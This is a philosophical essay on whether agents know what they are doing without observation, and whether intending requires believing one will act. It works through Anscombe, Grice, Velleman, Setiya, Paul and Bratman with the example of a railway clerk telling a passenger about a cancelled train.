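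Telling Ned is a harder case. If telling him only requires Mara to address her statement to him, she can know that she is telling him much as the painter knows that she is painting the wall. Ned has to be there, and she knows that he is because she saw him come to the window, but that is knowledge about her surroundings, like the painter's knowledge of which tin is which. If telling also requires Ned to recognise what she is doing, as Hinchman thinks, she cannot know that she is telling him unless she knows that he has understood, which she usually learns from his face or his reply.

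Mara may say, "I'm convincing this man that he needs the bus," and that may well be her aim. But whether Ned believes her depends on his judgement, and she learns whether she has succeeded by watching what he does. Still, Anscombe held that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't bring about the second. So if Mara accepts that telling Ned won't convince him, she cannot be telling him in order to convince him.

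### Slips, dead microphones and the wrong word

Suppose Mara means to say that the 9:15 is cancelled, but her tongue slips and she says "The 9:50 is cancelled." If somebody asks why she said that the 9:50 was cancelled, she will reply that she didn't know she had, so she did not say it intentionally. She also did not know that she was saying the 9:15 was cancelled, because she wasn't saying so. Her mistake is like that of Anscombe's agent who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. She corrects her words and keeps to what she meant to say. She needs her ears, or Ned's puzzled look, to catch the slip, but it does not follow that she relies on them to know what she is saying when she speaks correctly.

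Later Mara announces the cancellation to platform 4 from a soundproof booth, but the microphone is dead. She knows what she said, but she has not told the passengers anything, so on Özaltun's reading she did not know that she was telling them. The dead microphone is like chalk that doesn't write in Anscombe's example. The case where the microphone works is harder. Everything seems the same to Mara either way, so a critic will say that even then she knows only that, if the equipment is working, she is telling them. Özaltun answers that this makes the agent a bystander whose thoughts about her own actions come true only by luck.

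This answer is persuasive for a microphone that has worked for years, but much less so for one that fails every other day. Anscombe herself wrote, in a passage that Newstead quotes, that a person's performance, in its more immediate descriptions, only rarely differs from "what he supposes". Practical knowledge therefore seems to depend on the agent reliably succeeding, whether or not she also needs evidence of that success, as Grice thought.

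A speaker may also misunderstand a word. Railway staff call a train "curtailed" if it runs but stops short of its destination. In her first week, Mara thinks it means "cancelled" and tells Ned, "The 9:15 is curtailed." This is not a slip of the tongue, and she would say the same thing again. She thinks she is saying that the train is cancelled, but she is wrong because she has a false belief about English.

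That looks like a mistake of judgement, but Mara has also made a mistake in performance. Campbell describes a case in which someone drinks another person's coffee, thinking that it is her own. Her error also involves a false belief, but she corrects the drinking, by picking up the other cup, because she still means to drink her own coffee. Mara too will keep what she wanted to say and change the word. Anscombe's distinction concerns what an agent has to correct when her action and her account of it disagree, and it allows that she also needs true beliefs about her tools, including her words.

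### Hornsby and Moran on speaking

Philosophers of language disagree about what kind of knowledge a speaker has of her words. In Hornsby and Stanley's *Semantic Knowledge and Practical Knowledge* (2005), a pair of papers, Jennifer Hornsby argues that the knowledge of meaning people use when they speak is practical knowledge, and she connects it with the knowledge agents have as agents. On her view, speakers voice their thoughts directly. Jason Stanley denies this in his half, *Hornsby on the Phenomenology of Speech* (2005). He thinks speakers decide very quickly which words to use, and that these decisions justify what they go on to say.

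Anscombe's claim does not depend on who is right. If Mara chooses to say "cancelled" rather than "not running", she does not have to observe herself to know what she has chosen. But if Stanley is right that such choices rest on beliefs about what words mean, it is easier to see how Mara's mistake about "curtailed" could have kept her from knowing what she was saying.

In *The Exchange of Words* (2018), Moran applies the idea of practical knowledge to speech acts. Lawlor's *Telling as Joint Action* (2019) explains and criticises Moran's view. According to Moran, a speaker knows without observing herself whether she is asserting or promising. But he also thinks that an assertion requires speaker and hearer to "know together" what they are doing, and that this shared knowledge is the formal cause of the act.

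Lawlor thinks this asks too much. A dying woman, Genie, dimly perceives that somebody is in the room and confesses to an old crime. Her visitor understands and signals that he does, but she cannot perceive his signals. They do not know together what she is doing, yet she has given him a testimonial reason to believe that she committed the crime. Lawlor suggests treating telling as a joint action, in which the speaker proposes something and the hearer accepts. On this view, the speaker does her own part alone, which is to utter words with a particular communicative intention, and Genie can know that she is doing it without any sign from her visitor.

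Lawlor also argues that some speakers do not know even their own part. Sabine, who has long put up with her tennis partner's behaviour, blurts out, "You are so competitive!" Moran counts blurting as telling and contrasts it with talking in one's sleep. Lawlor replies that Sabine finds out what she has said only when she hears the words or sees her partner's face. But Lawlor assumes that Sabine had no intention to speak because she had not planned to, and people do many things intentionally without planning them, such as waving an arm. Anscombe's question "Why?" is a better test. If her partner asks why she said it and Sabine answers, "You've been shouting at me all morning," or even "I don't know why I said that," she accepts the question. If she honestly answers, "Did I say that out loud?", she refuses it, and it is doubtful that she was telling him anything.

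### Ten carbon copies

The most influential objection to Anscombe comes from Donald Davidson's essay "Intending" (1978). A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten carbon copies, but he is not sure the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If ten legible copies come out, he has made them intentionally, but while he was writing he did not believe he was succeeding. If knowledge requires belief, he did not know that he was making ten copies, and Anscombe was wrong to think that people always know what they are intentionally doing.

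Anscombe's defenders often reply that "is making" does not imply "will have made". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention points out, someone may be crossing the road even if a car hits her as she steps off the kerb. The man can likewise be making ten copies, and know that he is, without knowing that he will end up with ten. Paul notes that on this kind of view an agent needs to know only that her action is in progress, and will normally have to look to find out whether she has completed it. Özaltun thinks this reply concedes too much, because Anscombe's builder knows what the finished house is like.

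The reply works well if the man can check the bottom sheet and go over any faint letters, because he is then making ten copies all along, however many attempts he needs. It works badly if he has only one attempt. If no stroke reaches the tenth sheet, it is hard to see how he was ever making ten copies rather than nine. A defender could say that he intentionally wrote and pressed hard, and that the tenth copy was luck, like a beginner's bull's-eye at darts. But he wanted that copy and pressed hard to get it, and many people would say that he made it intentionally. If they are right, Anscombe's thesis holds for what an agent does under the more immediate descriptions, but not for every result the agent aims at against the odds.

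A speaker can be in the same position. One morning all the loudspeakers fail, and Mara shouts the cancellation from the footbridge to ten platforms, doubting that her voice will reach platform 10. She knows that she is announcing the cancellation. If the people on platform 10 hear her, she has told them what she meant to tell them, but she arguably did not know, as she shouted, that she was telling them.

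### Knowledge without belief

Most philosophers accept Davidson's assumption that people believe whatever they know. According to Paul, most of Anscombe's followers now claim only that an agent has a belief about what she is doing, and some philosophers identify the intention with a kind of belief. Campbell thinks Anscombe's own view was more radical. Anscombe described practical knowledge as knowledge "in intention", and Campbell takes her to mean that it involves an intention rather than the belief that ordinary knowledge involves.

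To allow for this, Campbell adopts John Hyman's account of knowledge as an ability, on which someone knows a fact if and only if that fact can be her reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something. A person who knows that the pangolin is endangered can give money to a wildlife charity because it is endangered. Abilities usually depend on something else, as a bird's ability to fly depends partly on its anatomy. Campbell proposes that the ability to use a fact as a reason normally depends on a belief, but depends on an intention when the fact is that one is intentionally doing something.

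Campbell supports this with Anscombe's test for distinguishing expressions of intention from predictions. Someone who says that she is going to the bar will defend this by saying that she owes a friend a drink, not by giving evidence that she is going. Campbell also considers what people say when they turn out to be wrong. Someone who learns that the pangolin is not endangered will say that she thought it was. But someone who sets out for the bar, runs into her housemate and absent-mindedly walks home with her will say that she meant to go to the bar. It would be strange for her to say that all the evidence had pointed to her going there.

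The last comparison proves less than Campbell needs. When Mara learns that the microphone was dead, she may well say, "I thought I was telling them," which sounds like a report of a belief. Campbell can allow for this, because an agent may have ordinary beliefs about her action as well as practical knowledge of it, and both can fail together. But then "I meant to" shows only that Mara had an intention, and leaves open whether she also had a belief.

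Campbell's better argument is that the proposal explains the features Anscombe described. Intentions help to determine what a person is intentionally doing, and they set a standard that her performance can fail to meet. If Mara's knowledge that she is answering Ned rests on her intention to answer him, we should expect this knowledge to help make her utterance an answer, and we should expect her to correct her words when they are not what she meant to say. A theory on which she merely believes that she is answering him needs another explanation for both facts.

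Even if knowledge does not require belief, the man with the carbon paper still seems to fail Hyman's test for knowing that he is making ten copies. He doubts that he is, so the fact that he is can hardly be his reason for cancelling an order for photocopies.

### The condition on speakers

If Anscombe is right, a speaker who intentionally tells a hearer something must know that she is doing so, except perhaps in long shots such as Mara's shout to platform 10. She must know this without observing herself or inferring it from evidence. Her understanding of what she is doing must help to make her utterance a telling. If her words are not what she meant to say, the mistake must be hers, and she must correct it by speaking again rather than by revising her account of what she meant. She must also be able to accept the question of why she is telling him, even if her only answer is that she has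 no particular reason.

Mara does not meet this condition when she talks in her sleep, since she would refuse the question if Ned woke her and asked it. She does meet it at the window, although she has not planned her words and does not yet know whether Ned believes her. A speaker would not meet it if she could find out what she was saying only by listening to herself or reading her words back, even if those words were reliable.

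## Grice's objection that deciding would be licensed wishful thinking

Anscombe wrote mainly about what an agent knows while she is acting. In his 1971 lecture "Intention and Uncertainty", published in the *Proceedings of the British Academy* (1973), Paul Grice asked what entitles someone to believe that she will do something she has decided on but not yet begun.

### "I may not be there"

In one of Grice's examples, a man tells a friend that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. The friend tells him he will enjoy it. The man replies that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend thinks he should have said at the start that he intended to go if he was not in prison or, to avoid mentioning the police, that he would probably be going.

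"I intend to go, but I might not" sounds wrong in much the same way. Grice took this to show that, in the strict sense of "intend", a person intends to do something only if she is sure she will do it. Many philosophers accept at least that intending to do something requires believing one will do it. This is called the belief condition, and philosophers who accept it are called cognitivists about intention.

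Davidson explained the oddity differently. Someone who says "I intend to go" usually gives her hearer to understand that she believes she will go, and he can complain if she does not believe it. But this may come from saying that she intends to go rather than from intending it. For Davidson, the concert-goer told the truth but misled his friend. Davidson also doubted that the friend's correction would make the statement more accurate. Besides going to prison, the man might fall ill or change his mind, and if he added a proviso for every such possibility, he would be telling his friend almost nothing.

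Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, tests the belief condition with a more ordinary remark. On a busy Friday, a woman's roommate tells her they are out of eggs, and she says, "I will probably go to the store today." She already seems to have some kind of intention. If she needs her car to get to the store, for example, it would be a mistake to lend it to a friend for the whole day. Yet she does not flatly believe she will go. Lennertz argues that she has either an ordinary intention without the belief or a partial intention, which does not commit her to going.

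Grice would presumably say that she does not intend to go in the strict sense, since he thought the concert-goer could properly have said "I should probably be going". This is consistent, but it means the strict sense of "intend" leaves out someone who already has to plan as people with intentions do. The speaker has to keep her car free just as she would if she were sure of going.

### Certainty without evidence

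If intending does require being sure, it is puzzling that people can form intentions simply by deciding. The puzzle has three premises:

1. A person who intends to do something is sure that she will do it.
2. She is entitled to be sure only if she has sufficient evidence that she will do it.
3. Before she decides, she usually lacks such evidence, and her reasons for deciding do not supply it.

Mara's reasons for telling Ned about his train are that he is waiting for it and that the bus leaves in ten minutes. These are good reasons to tell him, but they are not evidence that she will tell him. So it seems whenever she makes up her mind, she becomes sure of something she has no right to be sure of, even though there is normally nothing unreasonable about making up one's mind.

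Grice was objecting to a solution that Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart proposed in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). On their view, deciding what to do makes a person certain of what she will do, and this certainty does not need evidence. They therefore reject the second premise for a person's own voluntary actions. A supporter might add that if Mara looked through her record as a clerk to find out whether she was going to tell Ned, she would be treating telling him as something that might happen to her, like a sneeze, rather than something for her to decide.

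Grice complained that Hampshire and Hart's view would make a decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Russell's *Acting as a Reason* explains the reasoning behind this complaint, though it addresses a stronger view, on which the intention is itself the belief. It is normally reasonable to form an intention to do something because one wants to do it more than anything else, but normally unreasonable to form a belief without enough evidence because one wants it to be true. If forming an intention brings a belief with it, and no evidence supports that belief, then a person who decides does what a wishful thinker does. A student who becomes sure that she has passed an exam because she would love to have passed has made a mistake. Mara likewise becomes sure that she will tell Ned because she wants him to catch the bus, yet Hampshire and Hart's view permits her to be sure.

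The student's wish cannot change her mark, whereas Mara's decision normally leads her to speak, so the comparison may seem unfair. Grice could accept this difference. If Mara normally does what she decides to do, she can learn this about herself and use it as evidence that she will speak, and then her belief does not need a licence. Grice objects to the idea that she would be entitled to be certain even if she disregarded that evidence. Later philosophers have tried to defend beliefs of this kind without relying on prior evidence.

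### Inferring from one's own will

Grice's own theory is separate from this complaint. He kept the first two premises and looked for the missing evidence in the agent's will. In his terms, the agent first wills the action and then infers that she will do it. Mara might reason as follows, though she would hardly ever spell it out:

- My will is set on telling Ned.
- I am able to tell him.
- Nothing is going to stop me.
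- So I am going to tell him.

This changes the third premise of the puzzle. Mara still has no sufficient evidence before she makes up her mind, but she has it before she forms the belief, because the willing comes first. Willing must not contain the belief that she will act, or the belief would be part of its own evidence. Willing therefore cannot be the same as intending, which on Grice's view includes the belief.

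Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, reconstructs the theory as a set of conditions. For an agent S and an action A, S intends to do A if and only if:

- S wills to do A;
- S believes that she will do A;
- S's belief rests on an inference in which she takes the fact that she wills to do A as evidence that she will do it.

The last condition is needed because the first two could hold by coincidence. Clark imagines a child who wills to be ill so that he can stay at home. His throat is scratchy and his muscles ache, so he believes that he is going to be ill, but he does not think that willing it makes it more likely. Grice can say that the child does not intend to be ill, because the child bases his belief on his symptoms and not on his willing it.

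Grice agrees with Anscombe that an agent does not have to watch herself to find out what she is doing. Russell gives the example of someone who accidentally dials a friend's number by sitting on her phone. When she hears it ringing, she learns that she is calling somebody just as a person sitting next to her might. If she instead decides to call her friend and reaches for the phone, she can infer what she is doing from her decision, which she has access to in a way her neighbour does not. Grice and Anscombe still disagree because she is making an inference, even if it is easy and only she can make it in this way.

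### Belief or acceptance?

Grice's readers disagree about which attitude he thought intending requires. Clark and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention say it is belief, but Lennertz says in a footnote that Grice proposed the view about acceptance instead. Philosophers often use "acceptance" for an attitude that doesn't have to depend on evidence in the way belief does. For example, a barrister may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that her client was at home on the night of the burglary, while privately doubting it.

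If Grice had meant acceptance in this sense, his objection to Hampshire and Hart would have little force. The barrister is not thinking wishfully when she accepts what she has not established, because she is not wrong about anything if her client turns out to have been elsewhere. Clark similarly says that someone who assumes something false for the sake of argument is not in error, as someone who believed it would be. The objection about wishful thinking applies only to an attitude like belief, which leaves Mara mistaken if she never tells Ned. Grice's strict sense of "intend" also involves being "sure", which suggests more than the barrister's attitude. Even if Grice used the word "acceptance", he must have meant something that requires evidence as belief does, so "belief" describes his view better.

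### From 47.5% to 95%

Suppose that Ned is at the window and Mara has not made up her mind whether to tell him about his train, because she wonders whether to wait for a second message from the control room. She gives herself a 50% chance of deciding to tell him. She knows from experience that once she has decided to tell a passenger something, she does so 95% of the time. On the other occasions the telephone rings, or the passenger walks off. If she does not decide to tell him, she never will. Before she decides, then, her expectation of telling him should be:

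0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.475, or 47.5%.

Then she decides to tell him, and her expectation rises to 95%.

Mara has learned nothing new about Ned or the telephone, and she is no more reliable than she was a minute ago. On Grice's view, her new evidence is that she now wills to tell him. She already knew that she would probably tell him if she decided to, and now she knows that she has decided. A colleague who knew her record and heard her decision should also be 95% confident that she will tell him. Mara normally reaches that confidence first because she knows her decision without being told, but both rely on the same connection between her decisions and her actions.

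Mara would be thinking wishfully if she became 95% confident without this evidence. Suppose she dwells on how much Ned needs the bus and becomes convinced that she will tell him, although she still gives herself only an even chance of deciding to. Her evidence supports 47.5% confidence, and the rest comes from what she would like to be true. Hampshire and Hart do not say that she may do this, since they are talking about someone who has decided. But if deciding makes her certain, whatever the evidence, she goes to 100% when her record supports only 95%. The gap is larger for a more distractible clerk, who carries out only 60% of her decisions. If she also starts with an even chance of deciding, her confidence should rise from 30% to 60% when she decides, yet deciding would make her as certain as Mara.

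The distractible clerk is also a problem for Grice. She has decided to tell Ned, and most people would say that she intends to. But at 60% she can't be sure that she will, so she does not intend to in Grice's strict sense. Even Mara's case is doubtful. If 95% is enough for being sure, Grice needs to say roughly where being sure begins. If it is not, hardly anyone in a busy ticket office would count as intending anything in his strict sense.

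The calculation also assumes Mara is right about what she wills. Clark discusses an example of Sarah Paul's in which Anna decides to end an affair because it endangers her reputation and her children. Anyone who knew how passionately she loves the man, and how much she loathes her husband, would say she was never going to try. Paul says Anna has made the decision without ever really intending to break up with him, and Clark adds that she still believes she will. In Grice's terms, Anna seems to be inferring what she will do from a state of will that she is not in.

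Suppose that one in ten of Mara's apparent decisions is like Anna's, and that the 95% applies only to the others. When it seems to Mara that she has decided to tell Ned, she should then be 85.5% confident that she will (0.9 × 0.95). On Grice's view, a person who is right about her abilities and about what might stop her can still be too confident about her future actions, because she can be wrong about her will. Anna seems to have made this mistake, which counts in his favour.

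### The bad boss and the bookstore

Clark argues that Grice's conditions are both too weak and too strong. To show that they are too weak, Clark describes an employee who would love to scold his badly behaved boss, but needs the job and is too sensible to intend to do it. He knows from experience that he can't contain himself for ever, and he concludes that sooner or later he will scold his boss. He is drawn towards scolding him, believes that he will do it, and infers this from the state he is in, but he only predicts the scolding and does not intend it.

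A follower of Grice can reply that the employee wants to scold his boss but does not will it, because he has not made up his mind, as Mara has in the calculation above. Clark's example therefore refutes Grice only if willing is just a strong desire. But Grice has to say what else willing is, and he cannot say that it is an intention the employee had all along. He needs a state in which the agent has settled on acting but does not yet believe that she will act. Such a state doesn't seem impossible, and Anna's case shows why one might separate what a person's will is set on from what she believes she will do. But until Grice describes the state more fully, we cannot use his conditions to distinguish the employee from someone who has decided to scold his boss.

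Clark argues against the inference with an example from Michael Bratman, who has developed a theory of intentions as plans. A cyclist intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that he is absent-minded, especially when riding on "automatic pilot". If he thought about it, he would have no view on whether he will stop. So he intends to stop, but does not infer from the state of his will that he will stop.

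Grice could again answer that in the strict sense the cyclist does not intend to stop, or intends to stop only if he remembers. The second answer brings back Davidson's worry about provisos. Other cognitivists say that people in this position intend only to try. The encyclopedia's entry on intention points out that this does not help with forgetfulness. Someone who intends to post his bills on the way to work, knowing he may forget, has as much reason to doubt that he will try as to doubt that he will succeed.

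The cyclist is a more serious problem for Grice than the employee. Grice has to explain the employee's case, but the cyclist seems to have an ordinary intention, and the strict sense of "intend" excludes him, as it excludes the distractible clerk. Clark thinks the cyclist does believe that he will stop, in the sense that he has settled the question of what he will do, and that this belief does not rest on evidence. Clark therefore does not conclude that someone can intend without believing. If Clark is right, the case counts against Grice's inference but not against the belief condition, and Clark still has to explain what entitles the cyclist to his belief.

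### Does the belief do any work?

The encyclopedia's entry raises another objection to accounts like Grice's: the belief makes no difference to what the agent does. Mara wills to tell Ned, and this leads her both to speak and to believe that she will speak. If she somehow failed to draw the inference, she would presumably tell him just the same, because the belief only reflects what her will is already bringing about.

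Anscombe's followers have particular reason to dislike this result, since they think an agent's knowledge helps make her action what it is. Russell likewise holds that an action is intentional only if it happens because of the agent's practical knowledge, and argues that anyone who thinks the agent infers this knowledge from a state of her will must give up that view. By Aquinas's test, which Anscombe borrowed, Grice's agent would have speculative knowledge of her future, since she derives it from facts about her will and her abilities.

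Mara's belief that she will be talking to Ned for the next minute helps her plan. She may ask a colleague to take the next passenger, for example, and she could not plan this way if she had no idea what she was going to do. But the belief does not make her tell Ned, and her colleague could make the same arrangements if he believed it too. So the objection succeeds if Grice wanted to explain how intentions move people to act, but it matters less if he only wanted to say when it is strictly true that someone intends to do something.

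The difficulty Grice found in Hampshire and Hart remains despite this objection and Clark's cases. Anyone who gives up Grice's account of willing still has to explain why Mara may believe she will tell Ned if her only ground is that she has decided to.

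## What could justify believing that one will do as one intends

Grice thought that Mara needs evidence that she will tell Ned before she may believe that she will. Some philosophers who accept the belief condition think that she can get the evidence at the same time as the belief. Mara's decision gives her the belief and, together with her record of doing what she decides, good evidence for it, so she never has to hold the belief without evidence.

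### Beliefs that come true because someone holds them

Gilbert Harman, in "Practical Reasoning" (1976), and David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), answered Grice along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, they propose that a person may form a belief without sufficient prior evidence if she knows that, once she has formed it, it will be true and she will have sufficient evidence for it. A student who wants to have passed her exam doesn't qualify, because believing that she has passed won't change her mark. Mara does seem to qualify, because her belief that she will tell Ned is part of her intention to tell him, and the intention leads her to speak.

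Velleman identified the intention with the belief. For him, an intention is an expectation that the agent forms because she wants it to come true, that comes true because she has it, and that represents itself as being of this kind. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, shows why the definition mentions a desire. An insomniac may believe that he will not fall asleep and realise that this belief is keeping him awake. We wouldn't say that he intends to stay awake, but we might if he held this belief because he wanted to stay awake. Velleman originally held that such expectations move us to act because we have a general desire for self-knowledge. Once Mara expects to tell Ned, she has an additional motive to tell him, because doing so will show that she was right about herself. Her belief therefore helps to bring about her action, whereas on Grice's account it does not.

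Mara can work out beforehand that if she came to expect to tell Ned, she would tell him 95% of the time. It is debatable whether this is enough for her to know that the belief will come true. The distractible clerk carries out only 60% of her decisions, so she does not know that her expectations would be this reliable. The proposal therefore does not cover everyone who makes a decision.

It also doesn't settle which belief Mara should form. If she came to expect that she would say nothing to Ned, she would probably say nothing, and that expectation would be well supported too. According to Holton, in *Free Will XV*, Velleman thought that a person's ability to affirm either of two incompatible things about her future and be right helps us understand human freedom. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, finds a puzzle here. If Mara will be right whatever she believes, the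 prospect of being right gives her no reason to believe that she will tell Ned rather than that she won't.

Antill's solution is that Mara should believe whatever would be best if it were true. To separate this from what Grice complained of, Antill distinguishes the value of having a belief from the value of what is believed. Mara might enjoy thinking of herself as a helpful clerk, but that is no reason to believe that she will help. Ned's need for the bus, however, is a reason for her to tell him, and Antill argues that when her belief settles whether she tells him, his need is also a proper ground for believing that she will.

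### The leap across the chasm

Rae Langton objects that beliefs of this sort look like faith. In *Intention as Faith* (2004), she starts from William James's story of a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a terrible leap, unlike any he has tried before. If he is confident of getting across, his confidence steadies his feet and he succeeds, but if he doubts it, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. The confident climber's faith goes beyond his evidence, he has it because he wants to get across, and having it makes it true.

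Holton finds two worries in Langton's discussion. The first is whether anybody can form a belief in this way. Suppose someone tells you that a box contains a square of card whose colour is whatever you believe it to be. Even if you trust him completely, it is hard to see how you could come to believe that the card is green. The second worry is whether you would be right to believe it, since we normally expect beliefs to fit the facts, not the other way round.

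The card is the more troublesome case for Velleman. A prize for a green card would give you a reason to want it to be green, but it would not obviously make the belief easier to form. Mara easily decides to tell Ned. If deciding were just forming a belief that one wants to come true and expects to make itself true, forming the belief about the card should be about as easy as deciding to tell Ned.

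The leap is less damaging, because James's climber does not meet the condition that Harman and Velleman set. He has no evidence that he can make the leap, even in a confident mood, so he does not know that his belief will come true. For him to meet it, we would have to add that a guide has watched many climbers of his build and tells him that the confident ones all got across. His confidence then seems much less reckless. Even so, it plays a different role from Mara's decision. He may intend to jump whether or not he feels confident, but he needs faith that he will land on the other side.

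### Expecting to trip

Michael Bratman objected that Velleman's theory predicts too many motives. If people want to conform to their expectations, they should want to conform to all of them, including those that are not intentions. Someone who expects to trip over a step should feel as drawn to do so as to carry out her plans. Bratman called this "the problem of promiscuity".

Velleman's definition does not count the expectation of tripping as an intention, since the agent does not form it out of a desire to trip. But Bratman's objection is about motivation, so the definition does not answer it. A defender could reply that Mara's wish to stay on her feet outweighs her wish to have predicted correctly. But suppose she expects to say "um" before her next announcement and does not care whether she does. Then nothing outweighs her wish to be right, so the theory implies that she has some inclination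 to say "um" just because she expects to. Few people notice such an inclination. Velleman later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that operates below the level of the whole person. This might explain why few people notice the inclination, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, the same problem threatens this version.

### Knowing how to do it

Kieran Setiya agrees with Grice that beliefs in general need prior evidence, but thinks intentions are sometimes exempt, perhaps when the agent knows how to do what she intends. If she succeeds because she knows how, her success is to her credit, and so is the truth of her belief that she would succeed. Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, contrasts this with Velleman's view that Mara's belief gains its justification only once she has formed it. For Setiya, she has the justification in advance because she already knows how to tell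 a passenger something, though she does not infer from her know-how that she will tell him. Lillehammer, in *Practical Knowledge*, a review of Setiya's essays, adds that the agent need not clearly understand her own abilities. Someone who dives into the sea and swims ashore may have little idea what keeps him from sinking.

Setiya can easily explain the case of the climber who must leap a chasm. The climber does not know how to make the leap, so he is not exempt from needing evidence that he will make it, however much confidence would help him.

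But someone can know how to do something and still not do it. Paul replied to Setiya in "Intention, Belief, and Wishful Thinking" (2009), whose title recalls Grice's phrase. She denies that intending is a matter of belief or knowledge at all. As she told Marshall in *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*, a person can intend to quit smoking without knowing that she will quit. Such a smoker may know how to refuse a cigarette but doubt whether she will still be refusing them months later.

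Levy makes a similar point about the time between deciding and acting. Know-how does not stop people from forgetting, dithering or changing their minds. Someone who is already walking to the cafeteria for soup can usually ignore these possibilities, but someone who intends to visit a certain café when she is next in Paris cannot. So know-how works better as a condition on knowing what one is doing now than on knowing what one will do. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, quote Beddor and Pavese's version of this condition, that people who act intentionally know what they are doing in virtue of knowing how to do it.

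Setiya himself allows that an intention may involve less than full belief. He imagines someone recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back, under anaesthetic. He succeeds, and seems to do it intentionally, without believing that he is doing it. Setiya suggests that forming an intention may only make a person more confident than she would otherwise be. This fits both Mara and her distractible colleague. But they are equally good at telling passengers about trains, so their know-how cannot explain why one of them can justifiably be so much more confident than the other. The difference comes from the evidence of their records.

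### When the action is up to the agent

On Berislav Marušić's view, the smoker may believe that she will quit. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he argues that a person may believe she will do something without knowing that her intention will be effective, as long as she knows that carrying it out is up to her.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, develop this into a theory of intention. They compare two students who believe that they will fail an exam. One believes it because she has not studied, and the other because she has decided to fail in order to impress somebody she is in love with. The first student is trying to predict what will happen anyway. The second is settling what will happen, based on what seems worthwhile to her, and her belief is an intention. Marušić and Schwenkler claim that every intention is just a belief of this second kind.

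Marušić and Schwenkler's best evidence is the way people answer questions about their own plans. For example, a friend who wants to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. He thinks about the cost, the date and whether he would enjoy himself, not about how many weddings he has attended in the past. If his intention to go and his belief that he will go were separate states, he would need some way of getting from one to the other. On Marušić and Schwenkler's account they are not separate, so he needs no such step.

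They deny that this makes intentions leaps of faith. Daniel's reasons have to show that going to the wedding is worthwhile, not just that believing he will go would do him good. He must also take account of evidence about whether he can get there. But they think evidence of difficulty affects an agent differently from an onlooker. If the smoker learns that most people relapse, she can avoid her old friends and strengthen her resolve, and she need not conclude that she will fail. Only evidence that she cannot quit would oblige her to weaken or give up her belief that she will quit.

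That is right about what the smoker should do next, but less convincing about what she should believe once she has done it. Suppose she has taken every precaution and still has only one chance in three of quitting. A friend with the same information would not believe that she will quit. She can say that quitting is up to her, but her earlier attempts were also up to her, and she abandoned them.

Marušić and Schwenkler account for people who doubt they will do what they intend by arguing that intentions, like beliefs, can be partial. Annie intends to go to a party but may end up watching Netflix, because she has not completely made up her mind. Petra fully intends to fly to Paris, on the unspoken condition that no volcano stops all flights. The smoker fits neither description very well. She is not keeping the alternative open, as Annie is, and a relapse, unlike the volcano, would not have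 made it impossible to do what she intended.

Clark has a different objection to identifying intentions with beliefs. If someone intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic, her belief about where she would sleep was false, but it would be odd to say that her intention was false.

### Inferring it from the intention

Paul's "How We Know What We're Doing" (2009) revives Grice's idea that an agent infers what she will do. Grice's agent infers this from willing, a state he left unexplained. Paul holds that intending includes no belief that one will act, so her agent can infer it from the intention itself. Clark's employee, who can foresee that he will scold his boss one day, is not a problem for Paul, because he has no intention to infer from.

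In the interview with Marshall, Paul says that an intention is generally enough for an agent to know what she is doing or will do, unless she has evidence that limited ability, unfavourable circumstances or weak willpower will stop her. Paul admits that people are not aware of constantly making inferences about themselves, and suggests that the inference is too quick and easy to notice except when it fails. Her example is a driver on autopilot who intends to take his usual route home but has no beliefs about turning right or using his indicator. This example shows that a person can have an intention without the corresponding belief, but not that people who do have the belief have inferred it.

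Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, thinks that people normally do not infer what they will do from their intentions, and that they should not. He argues that when an action is up to us, our intentions are not such strong evidence that we must use them to predict what we will do. Daniel's case seems to support Ziska, since Daniel thinks about the wedding and not about his own state of mind. Paul can reply that Daniel thinks about the wedding to make his decision, and infers what he will do only after he has decided.

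Suppose Daniel learns that he cancels half of the trips he plans. He may still think the wedding just as worthwhile and still intend to go, but he should be less sure that he will be there, and his friend would want him to say so before she booked the room. We should expect this if his confidence depends on an inference from his intention. It is harder to explain if his intention and his belief that he will go are the same thing.

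Anscombe's followers will dislike this inference for the same reason they will dislike Grice's, and Paul accepts the consequence. According to *What we know when we act*, she thinks inferred knowledge of what one is doing is useful and important to agents but is not the mark of intentional action.

*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (Ratoff 2023) gives evidence an even larger role. On this view, Mara learns from experience of herself and others which ends she tends to pursue. She predicts that she will pursue one of them now and infers what she will probably do to achieve it. These predictions are her intentions. She needs no exemption from Grice's demand, because her evidence comes before her intention. But when Mara has not yet decided whether to wait for a second message, her evidence supports only a 47.5% chance that she will tell Ned. It is hard to see how she could decide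 what to do by predicting more carefully.

### Unposted bills

Paul's account of intention largely follows Bratman's, on which an intention is an element in a plan and does not require a belief that one will carry it out. For example, a man intends to post his bills on the way to work, but he knows he is forgetful and does not believe he will do it. He puts the envelopes in his bag, leaves home early enough to pass the postbox, and does not arrange to pay by telephone. He also sticks a note to the front door, which makes sense only because he intends to post the bills and doubts he will remember.

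The reply that he intends merely to try fits this man no better than it fits Bratman's cyclist. Levy quotes Holton's remark that it is not as though the bookstore were under siege. "Trying to post a letter" would be the right description if the postbox were jammed, but this man's only problem is that he may walk straight past it.

Bratman still has to explain why intentions should be consistent. If Mara knows that she cannot both catch the 5:10 home and work until six, it is irrational for her to intend to do both. Cognitivists have a simple explanation. She would believe that she will catch the train, that she will work until six, and that she will not do both, and these beliefs contradict one another. Their similar explanation of why she must intend the means to her ends is less successful. If she intends to catch the 5:10 and knows that she must leave her desk at five to do so, consistency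 seems to require only that she believe she will leave at five. As Bratman points out, this does not yet explain why she must intend to leave.

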